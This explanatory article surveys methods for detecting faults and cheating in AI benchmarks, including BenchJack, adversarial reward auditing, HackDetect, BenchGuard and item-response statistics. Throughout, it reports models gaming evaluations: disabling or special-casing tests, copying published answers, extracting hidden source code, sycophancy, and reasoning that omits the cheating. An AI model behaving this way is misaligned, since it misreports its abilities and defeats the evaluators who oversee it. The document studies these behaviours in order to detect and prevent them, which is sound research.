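An exploit counts only if it runs through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a test, which rules out editing the scorer beforehand. BenchJack is in effect a much stronger version of the empty-agent check, because it searches for the highest-scoring way to avoid the work, while the empty-agent check tries only one. Like any optimiser, it can also find faults that a sample of ordinary runs would miss.

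Wang and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and got a working exploit for each. On nine of them, the exploit passed at least 90% of the tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines very different kinds of task.

BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, since one flaw that affects every task matters more than dozens that affect one task each. The flaws are also weaker evidence than the exploits. An exploit's score shows that it works, but some flaws, such as unnecessary internet access, may be harmless unless combined with others.

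A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits passed almost no tasks, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions afresh, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. An evaluator who reran only the original exploits would have missed this and concluded that the repairs had worked. Where the agent and the scorer run in the same process, a patch can block one exploit and leave others working, and fixing that requires a redesign.

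Repeated attack and repair worked best on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds brought their exploitable share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit in those two, but that doesn't prove that none exists. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. Anyone who tightens a scoring rule should also rerun the known-good solutions, because a stricter rule can reject correct work.

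BenchJack's results also don't show how often models would find these exploits on their own. BenchJack analyzed each benchmark's source code with instructions to break the benchmark, while a tested model has instructions to do the task and may never see the scorer.

### Training one model to exploit another

A reward model has no lines of code that an attacker could read for loopholes, because its faults lie in what it learned to prefer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for those faults by training a language model, the Hacker, against a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits at the same time. The Hacker's training maximises

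reward + λ log *A* − β × (departure from its starting model),

where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a reply is genuine. The second term is zero when the Auditor is certain that a reply is genuine and falls steeply as its suspicion grows. The Hacker therefore does best with replies that score highly and also get past the Auditor. The last term keeps it from drifting into gibberish.

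High reward alone can't count as a find, since good replies earn it too. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare the Hacker's reply with two existing replies to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. They compute two quantities:

- *G* is the amount by which the Hacker's reply outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies.
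- *C* measures whether the Hacker's reply differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred reply does, according to the reward model's internal activations. It is 1 when the directions match.

The Auditor is trained on replies where (1 − *C*) × *G* is large. Suppose the rejected reply scores 1, the preferred reply 3 and the Hacker's reply 6, so *G* is 1.5. If the Hacker's reply has *C* = 0.2, the product is 1.2. If it has *C* = 0.9, the product is only 0.15. The reply with the lower *C* is much more suspicious, although both earn the same reward.

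This rule is an informed guess about which replies are exploits, since an excellent but unusual reply could also have a low *C*. The search therefore produces a detector that developers can use in later training, rather than a list of confirmed flaws that can be counted like BenchJack's exploits.

They do so by multiplying each reward by *A* raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a reply that scores 6 but has *A* = 0.1 receives only 0.6. Rewards must be positive, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means using a trick to pass visible programming tests.

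| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | Rewards adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Mean length in the length-bias test (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

The adjustment barely reduced helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 after ordinary training, and the model solved slightly more held-out programming problems. But the model still gamed tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also uses only the reward model's activations, so it can't distinguish a short bluff from a short, careful answer if their activations are the same.

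Any search that relies on an automated judge can end up fooling the judge. For example, a search for prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous advice might produce harmless replies that the judge mistakes for dangerous ones. The search would then report a weakness in the chatbot when the weakness was in the judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that language models can manipulate labelling systems to improve their apparent performance. The remedy is to check a sample of the judge's verdicts independently.

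### Tracing a score back to a shortcut

To find out whether a system used a shortcut, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audit its runs after they have finished. Their method, HackDetect, first picks out events in a transcript that might matter. A language model then looks for three links:

- *exposure*: the benchmark put information or control within reach that could replace the ability it is supposed to test
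- *use*: the agent took advantage of it
- *credit*: the scoring rule rewarded the result

In one benchmark, AutoLab, an agent has to produce an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. One agent submitted the best known design, which is public, with no sign that it had searched for one itself. It received full marks, so all three links were present. HackDetect doesn't flag an agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, or one that copies hidden answers but scores zero. It makes one exception to the three-link rule, flagging an empty submission that earns credit, because the scoring rule is at fault even though the agent exploited nothing.

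The distortion is the exploit score minus the intended score, which is the agent's score on the same task without the shortcut. In one constructed test, a method had to work out from data which variables cause which, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so the distortion was 0.621.

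The intended score has to come from a rerun with the shortcut removed or another suitable comparison, not from a guess by the language model. Most runs have no such comparison. Shao and colleagues had five, with distortions between 0.447 and 1.00, but these individual cases don't show how large inflation typically is. The distortion can also be zero for an agent that cheated, if it would have solved the task anyway.

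Across 2,385 transcripts, the share with a supported finding varied widely between sets. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) had one, mostly because agents found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs (67%) had one. No other set exceeded 22%, and five sets totaling 820 transcripts had none. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (23 of 106), the researchers had audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious, so those shares can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3%.

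On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science transcripts, HackDetect had a precision of 94% (29 of 31 flags) and a detection rate of 76% (29 of 38 cases of copying). It flagged 2 of the 12 honest solutions. At that false-alarm rate, precision would fall to about 19% on a benchmark where only 5% of runs involved copying. But 12 honest solutions are too few to estimate this rate reliably, and the 820 transcripts without a finding suggest it is much lower elsewhere.

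Some shortcuts leave little evidence for an auditor to find. In three of the labelled runs, the model answered from memory without using any tools, and these were treated as outside the audit's scope. Other shortcuts look like ordinary programming. In a speed test, one agent saved its results during the warm-up run and looked them up during the timed run. Saving results is normal practice, so a reviewer would object only after noticing that both runs used the same inputs.

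### Cheating in government evaluations

CAISI applied transcript review to evaluations it had already run for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models read each transcript together with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the results include detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

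| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles from competitions | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or adding special cases for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version, attacks on known software vulnerabilities | Causing the required effect without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

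On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which makes those tasks a region with over-credit.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, so its counts of attempts may be too low. Evaluators can correct a score using only the successful cases, but they also need the failed attempts to judge whether a model will break rules.

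The reviewers were noticeably more reliable when they could see the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate answers to hacking puzzles for shortcuts, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. A known-good solution therefore helps with reading transcripts as well as testing a scoring rule.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so asking the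 model is not enough. The institute's automated monitor checks actions as well as reasoning, but it still gives only a lower bound on how often models cheat.

A hidden test can supply evidence that doesn't depend on what the model reveals. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly asked coding agents to improve their score on test data whose answers were in the working folder. The researchers kept a second set of test data out of the agents' reach. In a pilot with two models, all ten runs reached 100% on the public data, while average accuracy on the hidden data stayed near 81%. Over-tuning without an exploit can also produce a gap like this, so the researchers used a language model to inspect the code and checked its findings by hand. In the main experiment, 403 of 1,326 runs contained an exploit.

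More capable agents exploited the public answers more often in this experiment, with a rank correlation of up to 0.77. AISI saw no such trend, though it compared far fewer models, all of them strong. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an explicit warning against exploiting the answers cut the share of runs that did so from 100% to 8.3%. A cheating rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not carry over to other tests.

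### How to count the runs that cheated

An evaluator who finds exploits in transcripts has to decide what to do with those runs. This decision had an extreme effect when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

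| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last is about 24 times as long.

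Discarding the runs may sound like a neutral compromise, but it changes which tasks the estimate is based on. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks and 10 attempts at thirty-hour tasks, with these results:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheated | Success rate if cheating counts as failure | If discarded | If counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
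| 8 hours | 8 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 30 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | No data | 100% |

The model's success rate falls below 50% before eight hours if cheating counts as failure, but is still above 50% at thirty hours if cheating counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves a success rate of 67% at eight hours and no data at thirty, so the horizon could be almost anywhere above eight hours. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks in the same way. The upper end of its interval for the horizon is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

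Each treatment also assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed all of them, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut on tasks it could have solved. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the remaining runs, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

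METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depends heavily on which cheating runs METR detects and how it treats them, and any cheating it missed still counts as success, even in the lowest estimate. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The figure of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

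METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

When cheating is rare, how evaluators treat it hardly affects the scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a review of all 2,912 runs behind its 14-model leaderboard. The reviewers set eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. CAISI suggests discarding violations when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. Because the task mix changed in METR's results, it makes sense to check whether the violations all fall on the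 same tasks, even when there are few.

Evaluators who exclude such runs can at least report how many there were. *RSI-Master* (2026), which studies agents that run experiments to improve AI models, excludes the scores of experiments that broke the rules but counts those experiments in the violation rate. Readers can then see how much of an agent's work was excluded.

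## Flagging suspect items from answer patterns and benchmark files

Attacking a benchmark or reading thousands of transcripts takes a lot of computing and labour. Evaluators can often make a first list of suspect items with less of both by using existing material, such as other models' answers, outcomes a company has recorded over months, and the benchmark's own files.

### Items that strong models fail and weak models pass

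Suppose six models have answered five questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.74 | |

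On each of the first four questions, the models that pass have higher totals on average than those that fail. But on Q5, the two models that pass average 1.5 points overall, while the four that fail average 3.

The *item-total correlation* measures this pattern. For item *j*, it is the correlation across models between the marks on that item, *Xⱼ*, and the total scores, *S*:

*rⱼ* = Cov(*Xⱼ*, *S*) / (σ(*Xⱼ*) σ(*S*))

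The total includes the item itself, which makes Q5 look slightly better than it should. Leaving Q5 out of the total lowers its correlation to −0.88. In a benchmark with hundreds of items, the difference is negligible.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why a negative value is suspicious. People who report an average score usually assume that it summarizes a model's ability. If it does, ability is a single number θ, and a model's chance of passing item *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *zⱼ*)), where *zⱼ* is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. A more able model then has a better chance on every item, so no two items can have a negative covariance, and every item has a positive correlation with the total. These results hold for any formula in which the chance of passing each item rises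 with ability.

A wrong answer key is the simplest way to break this pattern. One econometrics question in MMLU asks what a parsimonious model is, and the key marks the opposite of the right answer as correct, that it includes too many variables, so models that know the term lose the point. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that didn't realise "bird" meant a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better, because they got credit for avoiding a harmful stereotype.

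### What experts found among the flagged questions

Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. For the expert review, they used the average *tetrachoric correlation* between an item and all the others, a statistic similar to the item-total correlation. A tetrachoric correlation treats each right-or-wrong mark as showing whether a hidden, normally distributed score passed a threshold, and estimates the correlation between two items' hidden scores.

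They flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and gave them to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real flaw, such as an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a grader that rejected correct answers.

That precision is less impressive where faults are common. Among the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 30 were invalid, so a reviewer who picked 50 questions at random would find around 15 faults. Nearly all 30 were grading faults. The grader took the last number in a reply as the answer and treated "15.0" as different from "15". An earlier revision of GSM8K covered only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and it labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. A flag's precision therefore depends on what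 the reviewers count as a fault, and anyone who runs GSM8K with a better grader will find far fewer faults.

These faults can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the earlier revision. Their reviewer, guided by the flags, found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed.

Language models can do a first round of review. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, with the answer key and several models' replies, and asked it to classify the question as valid or invalid. They report a precision of 98%. Only about 30 of the questions were invalid, and precision can hardly come out at 98% with so few, so the figure may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

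The typical false alarm is a valid item that tests a different skill from the rest. For example, 90% of the requests in a safety benchmark might be dangerous and 10% harmless but alarming in their wording. A model that refuses everything would do well on the dangerous requests and badly on the harmless ones. The harmless requests may therefore correlate negatively with the total score even though they are scored correctly, and deleting them would make the benchmark worse.

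Chance also causes false alarms. If a sound item has a true correlation of 0.2 and 80 unrelated models answer it, the measured correlation will fall below zero about 3% of the time. Real models share training data and designs, so 80 of them provide less information than 80 unrelated ones. When Truong and colleagues tested on GSM8K, precision rose as they added more models and more varied ones. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

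This method can't detect errors that all the models share. If every model makes the same mistake as the answer key, every model passes, and no correlation can be computed because the scores on that item don't vary. The same is true when every model fails, so evaluators must choose such items by another rule, such as how many models solve them.

Some faults make an item look better. In the experiment by Chen, Lau and colleagues, more capable agents exploited the public answers more often. A task with such an exploit could have a strongly positive item-total correlation, because the strongest agents would be the ones to pass it. A fault that affects most of a benchmark is also hard to detect, because it distorts the total score that each item is compared with.

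### Segments in which a fast measure points the wrong way

Answer patterns contain no information about real value, but some organisations do measure it, after a delay, for part of their data. Web companies, for example, test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. They may care whether customers stay for a year, but they can't wait that long for each decision, so they use a fast proxy such as clicks. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) uses past experiments that recorded both measures to look for segments of users where the proxy misleads. An AI developer could do the same with an automated score and a record of which customers had to ask for help again within a month.

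PROXIMA calls a segment *fragile* if the change's effect on the proxy in that segment has the opposite sign to its long-term effect on all users. This is not quite the same as a score inversion, which depends on the long-term effect in the segment itself. Suppose a video site tests a new recommendation system on four equally large segments:

| Segment | Effect on clicks | Long-term effect on viewing | PROXIMA's rule | Do clicks mislead here? |
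|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | +3% | +4% | Not fragile | No |
| Occasional users | −1% | −2% | Fragile | No |
| Heavy users | +2% | −3% | Not fragile | Yes |
| Returning users | −1% | +3% | Fragile | Yes |
| All users | +0.75% | +0.5% | | |

This rule raises a false alarm for occasional users, whose clicks correctly show that the change harms them. It also misses the fault in heavy users, who click more even though the change drives them away. Amudala chose the rule because a team usually has to decide whether to launch a change for everyone, and wants to know whether a segment's clicks support that decision. An evaluator looking for faults in the proxy should instead compare the change's effect on clicks with its long-term effect within each segment, if there is enough long-term data.

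Amudala tested PROXIMA on simulated experiments made from two public datasets. For one, he randomly split the 14 million records of an advertising trial into 50 experiments, each with 12 segments. The proxy was website visits and the long-term outcome was purchases. The rule marked 13% of segments as fragile.

Much of that 13% may be due to chance. The visit rate was 4.85% among people who could see the adverts and 4.55% among the others. If this effect were the same in every segment, and the segments were equal in size, random variation alone would give the measured effect the wrong sign in about 9% of them. Amudala acknowledges that the method does not correct for such sign changes.

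The other dataset came from a short-video service with 7,176 users, and 68% of its segments were fragile. Amudala suggests that heavy users had little room to watch more. The segments were small, but noise alone would reverse only about half the signs, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The best proxies led to the right launch decision in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. However, the long-term outcome favoured launching in the same numbers of experiments, so launching everything would have worked just as well. The results show how to apply the rule, but we can't tell from them how many of the fragile segments contained a misleading proxy.

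Segment statistics can reveal a reversal only if someone has defined a suitable segment. If clicks mislead only for users with slow connections, dividing users by how much they watch will hide the fault in the averages. The trusted outcome can also share the proxy's error. For example, a customer who never discovers that a chatbot gave her false advice will be satisfied both immediately and a month later.

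### Checking a benchmark's files against each other

Many faults are visible before any model is tested. Some show up only when someone compares the benchmark's files, because each file seems reasonable on its own. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one task required agents to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script looked for the drugs' names, such as "Foscarnet". Another task required agents to use one data file, but the reference program read a different one.

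Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, automate this comparison with a tool called BenchGuard. For each task, it gives a language model the instruction, the reference program, the evaluation script and a description of the software environment. In a single call, the model works through six steps:

1. Work out what output the instruction asks for.
2. Trace the reference program and check that it uses the right data, method and output format.
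3. Trace the evaluation script and check that it tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for missing or contradictory requirements in the instruction. Ignore details that an agent could discover by looking, such as column names, but report undisclosed choices of method.
5. Check for missing software, wrong file paths and tasks that exceed the available resources.
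6. Merge findings that a single fix would resolve, split those that need separate fixes, and report each one with the relevant lines of code, a severity and a confidence.

BenchGuard also runs simple fixed checks in parallel. It drops findings that the model rates below 0.3 in confidence, and a person has to judge the rest. These ratings are the model's own estimates, and Tu and colleagues warn that they aren't calibrated probabilities.

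ScienceAgentBench had already passed several rounds of review by its creators and nine subject experts. BenchGuard's audit uncovered 12 more defects that the creators confirmed: seven in the instructions, four in the reference programs and one in an evaluation script. Tu and colleagues then measured how many of the 12 each of five models identified exactly. In a second version of the audit, the model also saw a program that an agent had written for the task.

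| Model doing the audit | Benchmark files only | With an agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| All five combined | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

An agent's program helps because it shows how someone else might reasonably read the instruction. Auditing all 102 tasks with all five models cost $22.72 using only the files and $27.57 with the programs added. The 12 of 12 result shows how reliably the models find these 12 defects again, but it is not a detection rate for all the defects in the benchmark, since the list came from BenchGuard's own audits.

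BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a more independent comparison because experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model exactly identified 13 of them, and the five models together identified 20. Another language model decided which findings matched which issues. When two other models each did the matching instead, the five-model total fell to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

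Running five models increases the detection rate but also the amount of checking. They produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, counting repeats, and only 111 of these (29%) at least partly matched an expert's revision. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged 24 to be strong evidence of further inconsistencies, in five tasks. Most of the rest were complaints about scoring that had no demonstrated effect, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that agents already had. The sorting took less than an hour, so the low precision is tolerable for a benchmark of this size.

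One of those five tasks shows why experts can overlook a defect. The instruction was to find all significantly changed genes, but the reference program silently dropped two samples from the data. All five models flagged this, while the expert reviewers left it alone. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the program knew a good reason for dropping the samples and didn't notice that it was missing from the instruction.

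Comparing files cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share, such as the same unsuitable statistical test in the instruction, reference program and evaluation script. The one BIXBench issue that all five models missed completely was the meaning of "frequency ratio" in one question.

Corrections can also lower scores. After BenchGuard flagged issues in ScienceAgentBench, its creators repaired the ones they confirmed. Success rates for several untrained models then rose by 0.3 to 1.7 points, while one trained model's score on a different measure fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. The original scores were therefore too low for some systems and too high for at least one.

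AgentSuite, by Suh, Ji and colleagues (2026), is closely related to BenchGuard and checks agent benchmarks component by component. According to Tu and colleagues, AgentSuite uses a list of issue types to filter out flawed tasks, while BenchGuard locates the inconsistency and proposes a repair. Filtering is quicker, but a false alarm removes a sound task. If the flawed tasks are concentrated in one region of the benchmark, filtering can also leave that region with no tasks.

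### Comparing expected behaviour with a written policy

Tasks in benchmarks for customer-service agents can also be checked against the company's policy. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) ask a language model to give each task two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and one for how well it follows the policy.

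In one computer-generated airline task, a customer wants to cancel a booking. The policy requires the agent to ask for the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling, but the expected behaviour is to begin by helping to change the booking and asking for a payment method. The judge gave this task a low rating of 6 for following the policy. The rating suggests that the task may under-credit agents, because one that obeyed the policy might lose marks.

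The language-model judges' ratings agree only moderately with a person's. One of the researchers rated 50 tasks, and on the policy question the rank correlation with three judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.55. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.32 means that the person and the judge ordered about two-thirds of task pairs the same way. This agreement is high enough to decide which tasks to read first, but not to delete tasks automatically.

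The typical false alarm is a task whose expected behaviour is described correctly but briefly. Koren and colleagues had two judges rate the 50 hand-written airline tasks in τ³-bench, which often state only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The judges deducted marks when a task omitted steps that the policy requires. The average policy ratings were only 5.28 and 3.80, in the same range as benchmarks written by much weaker models. The detailed descriptions written by stronger models scored higher, so a low average may reflect a benchmark's style more than its errors.

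These ratings also don't cover the scoring code. τ-bench's scoring rule let an agent pass impossible tasks by doing nothing, and a judge that reads only the request, the policy and the expected behaviour would miss this flaw. BenchGuard reads the code, but Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool-use benchmarks for future work.

Koren and colleagues also measure which parts of the policy a benchmark tests. They have a language model list the rules that each customer's request would break, and they count a rule as covered if the requests in at least three tasks would break it. τ³-bench's airline tasks covered 31% or 46% of the rules, depending on which model made the lists.

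### Concepts that a benchmark leaves out

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing coverage without a written policy. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activations for each piece of text as a combination of only a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as legal language or football, and a language model can label each one.

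For each concept *c* and task *i*, let *s*(*c*, *i*) be the feature's average activation over the words and word fragments in the task. Bohacek and colleagues compute two figures:

- coverage = total of *s*(*c*, *i*) over the benchmark, divided by the same total for the average concept
- model performance = Σ *mᵢ* *s*(*c*, *i*) / Σ *s*(*c*, *i*), where *mᵢ* is the benchmark's score for the model on task *i*

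A coverage of 1 means the concept is as prominent as the average concept. Model performance on a concept is the average task score, weighted by the concept's activation on each task. If a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three tasks, and the model scores 1, 0 and 1 on them, its performance on that concept is 0.8.

An analysis using Llama 3.1 8B found 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks in a suite, including legal concepts and ones about an AI system's own instructions and limits. English football was among the best-covered concepts. Most gaps in a single benchmark are harmless. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need questions about football. When a language model judged which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama dictionary of concepts. The method can't detect that a benchmark lacks a concept if the concept isn't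 in the dictionary.

It is even less suited to finding wrong rewards, because it takes the benchmark's scores *mᵢ* as correct. In the earlier airline example, the candidate got high marks for promising refunds that the company didn't owe. A concept-level analysis would have good coverage of refunds and list them among the model's strengths.

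## How the choice of flagged regions changes the detection rate

Most of the methods above rank suspect regions, and someone has to decide how far down the ranking to look. That decision can change the detection rate by a factor of ten for the same method, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its selection rule.

### One set of gaps and six selection rules

Suppose an evaluator divides a benchmark into 200 regions, of which 20 are faulty. In each region, she measures the gap between the candidate's score and the reference's, in units of the gap's standard error. The measured gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 in the 180 sound regions and 2 in the 20 faulty ones. The table shows what six selection rules would find on average.

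| Selection rule | Regions flagged | Faulty regions among them | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above 1 | 45.4 | 16.8 | 37% | 84% |
| Gap above 1.645 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 59% | 64% |
| Twenty largest gaps | 20 | 12.2 | 61% | 61% |
| Ten largest gaps | 10 | 7.9 | 79% | 39% |
| Gap above 3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 93% | 16% |
| Ten regions at random | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |

The first five rules use the same gaps, so they share an AUROC of 0.92, but their detection rates range from 16% to 84%. The example leaves out regions like rebooking in the airline case, where the better candidate scores higher because it is better. Including such regions would lower the precision of all five rules.

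Flagging the ten regions with the largest gaps gives high precision, but it can find at most half of 20 faults, however accurate the gaps are. It would also flag ten regions in a benchmark with no faults. Truong and colleagues flagged a fixed number too, the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. This was suitable for measuring how many flags the experts would confirm, but would not have been for estimating the detection rate. If GSM8K has 88 invalid questions, as the earlier revision reported, 50 flags could find at most 57% of them.

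Lowering the threshold from 1.645 to 1 flags about 24 more regions and finds four more faults, so each extra fault takes about six inspections to find. Inspecting regions at random would take ten per fault. Six inspections are quick when the reviewer only has to check an answer key, but slow when each one means reading hours of an agent's transcripts.

Ten random regions contain at least one faulty region about 66% of the time, because the chance that all ten are sound is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191, or 34%. So if a paper's main evidence is that its method found a real fault in ten regions, a random draw of the same size would also have found one about two times out of three. With 20 random regions, the figure is 89%. Reporting the number of faults per inspection alongside the random rate is more informative. Here, the method finds 7.9 faults per ten inspections, compared with 1 per ten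 for random inspection.

Accuracy, the share of regions that a method classifies correctly, is also a poor guide when faults are rare. In this example, flagging nothing is 90% accurate, and the 1.645 rule is 92% accurate.

### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of sound regions only if the evaluator has the right distribution of gaps for those regions. In practice, she has to estimate that distribution from regions she trusts. Suppose she takes 20 regions she knows are sound and sets the threshold at the largest gap among them. On average, this also flags about 5% of other sound regions. But both this rate and the detection rate depend heavily on which 20 regions she draws. In nine draws out of ten, the false-flag rate lies between 0.3% and 14%, and the detection rate between 21% and 82%.

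Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar sensitivity in tools that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. Changing the reference examples changed which kinds of attack a tool caught, and thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often did not keep the intended false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

The evaluator should also choose the rule before she sees the gaps. If she notices a known fault with a gap of 1.5 and lowers the threshold to include it, the detection rate on this benchmark will overstate how well the rule will do on the next one. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) similarly recommends that, before looking at any cases, journals that check for forbidden uses of AI state what rate of false accusations they will tolerate.

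### False flags among many regions

If all 200 regions were sound, the 1.645 threshold would still flag about ten of them, and the largest gap would typically be about 2.7. An evaluator who judged that region without accounting for the other 199 would think she had strong evidence of a fault.

There are two different things she might want to control. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (2025) separates the chance that a selection contains any mistake from the average share of the selection that is mistaken. A method could have a 90% chance of including at least one patient wrongly even though only 1% of the patients it selects don't belong. In the 200-region example, the two aims lead to very different thresholds:

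| Aim | Threshold | Chance of at least one false flag | False share of flags | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of flagging each sound region | 1.645 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 64% |
| About one flag in ten is false | 2.79 | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| At most a 5% chance of any false flag | 3.48 | 4% | 3% | 7% |

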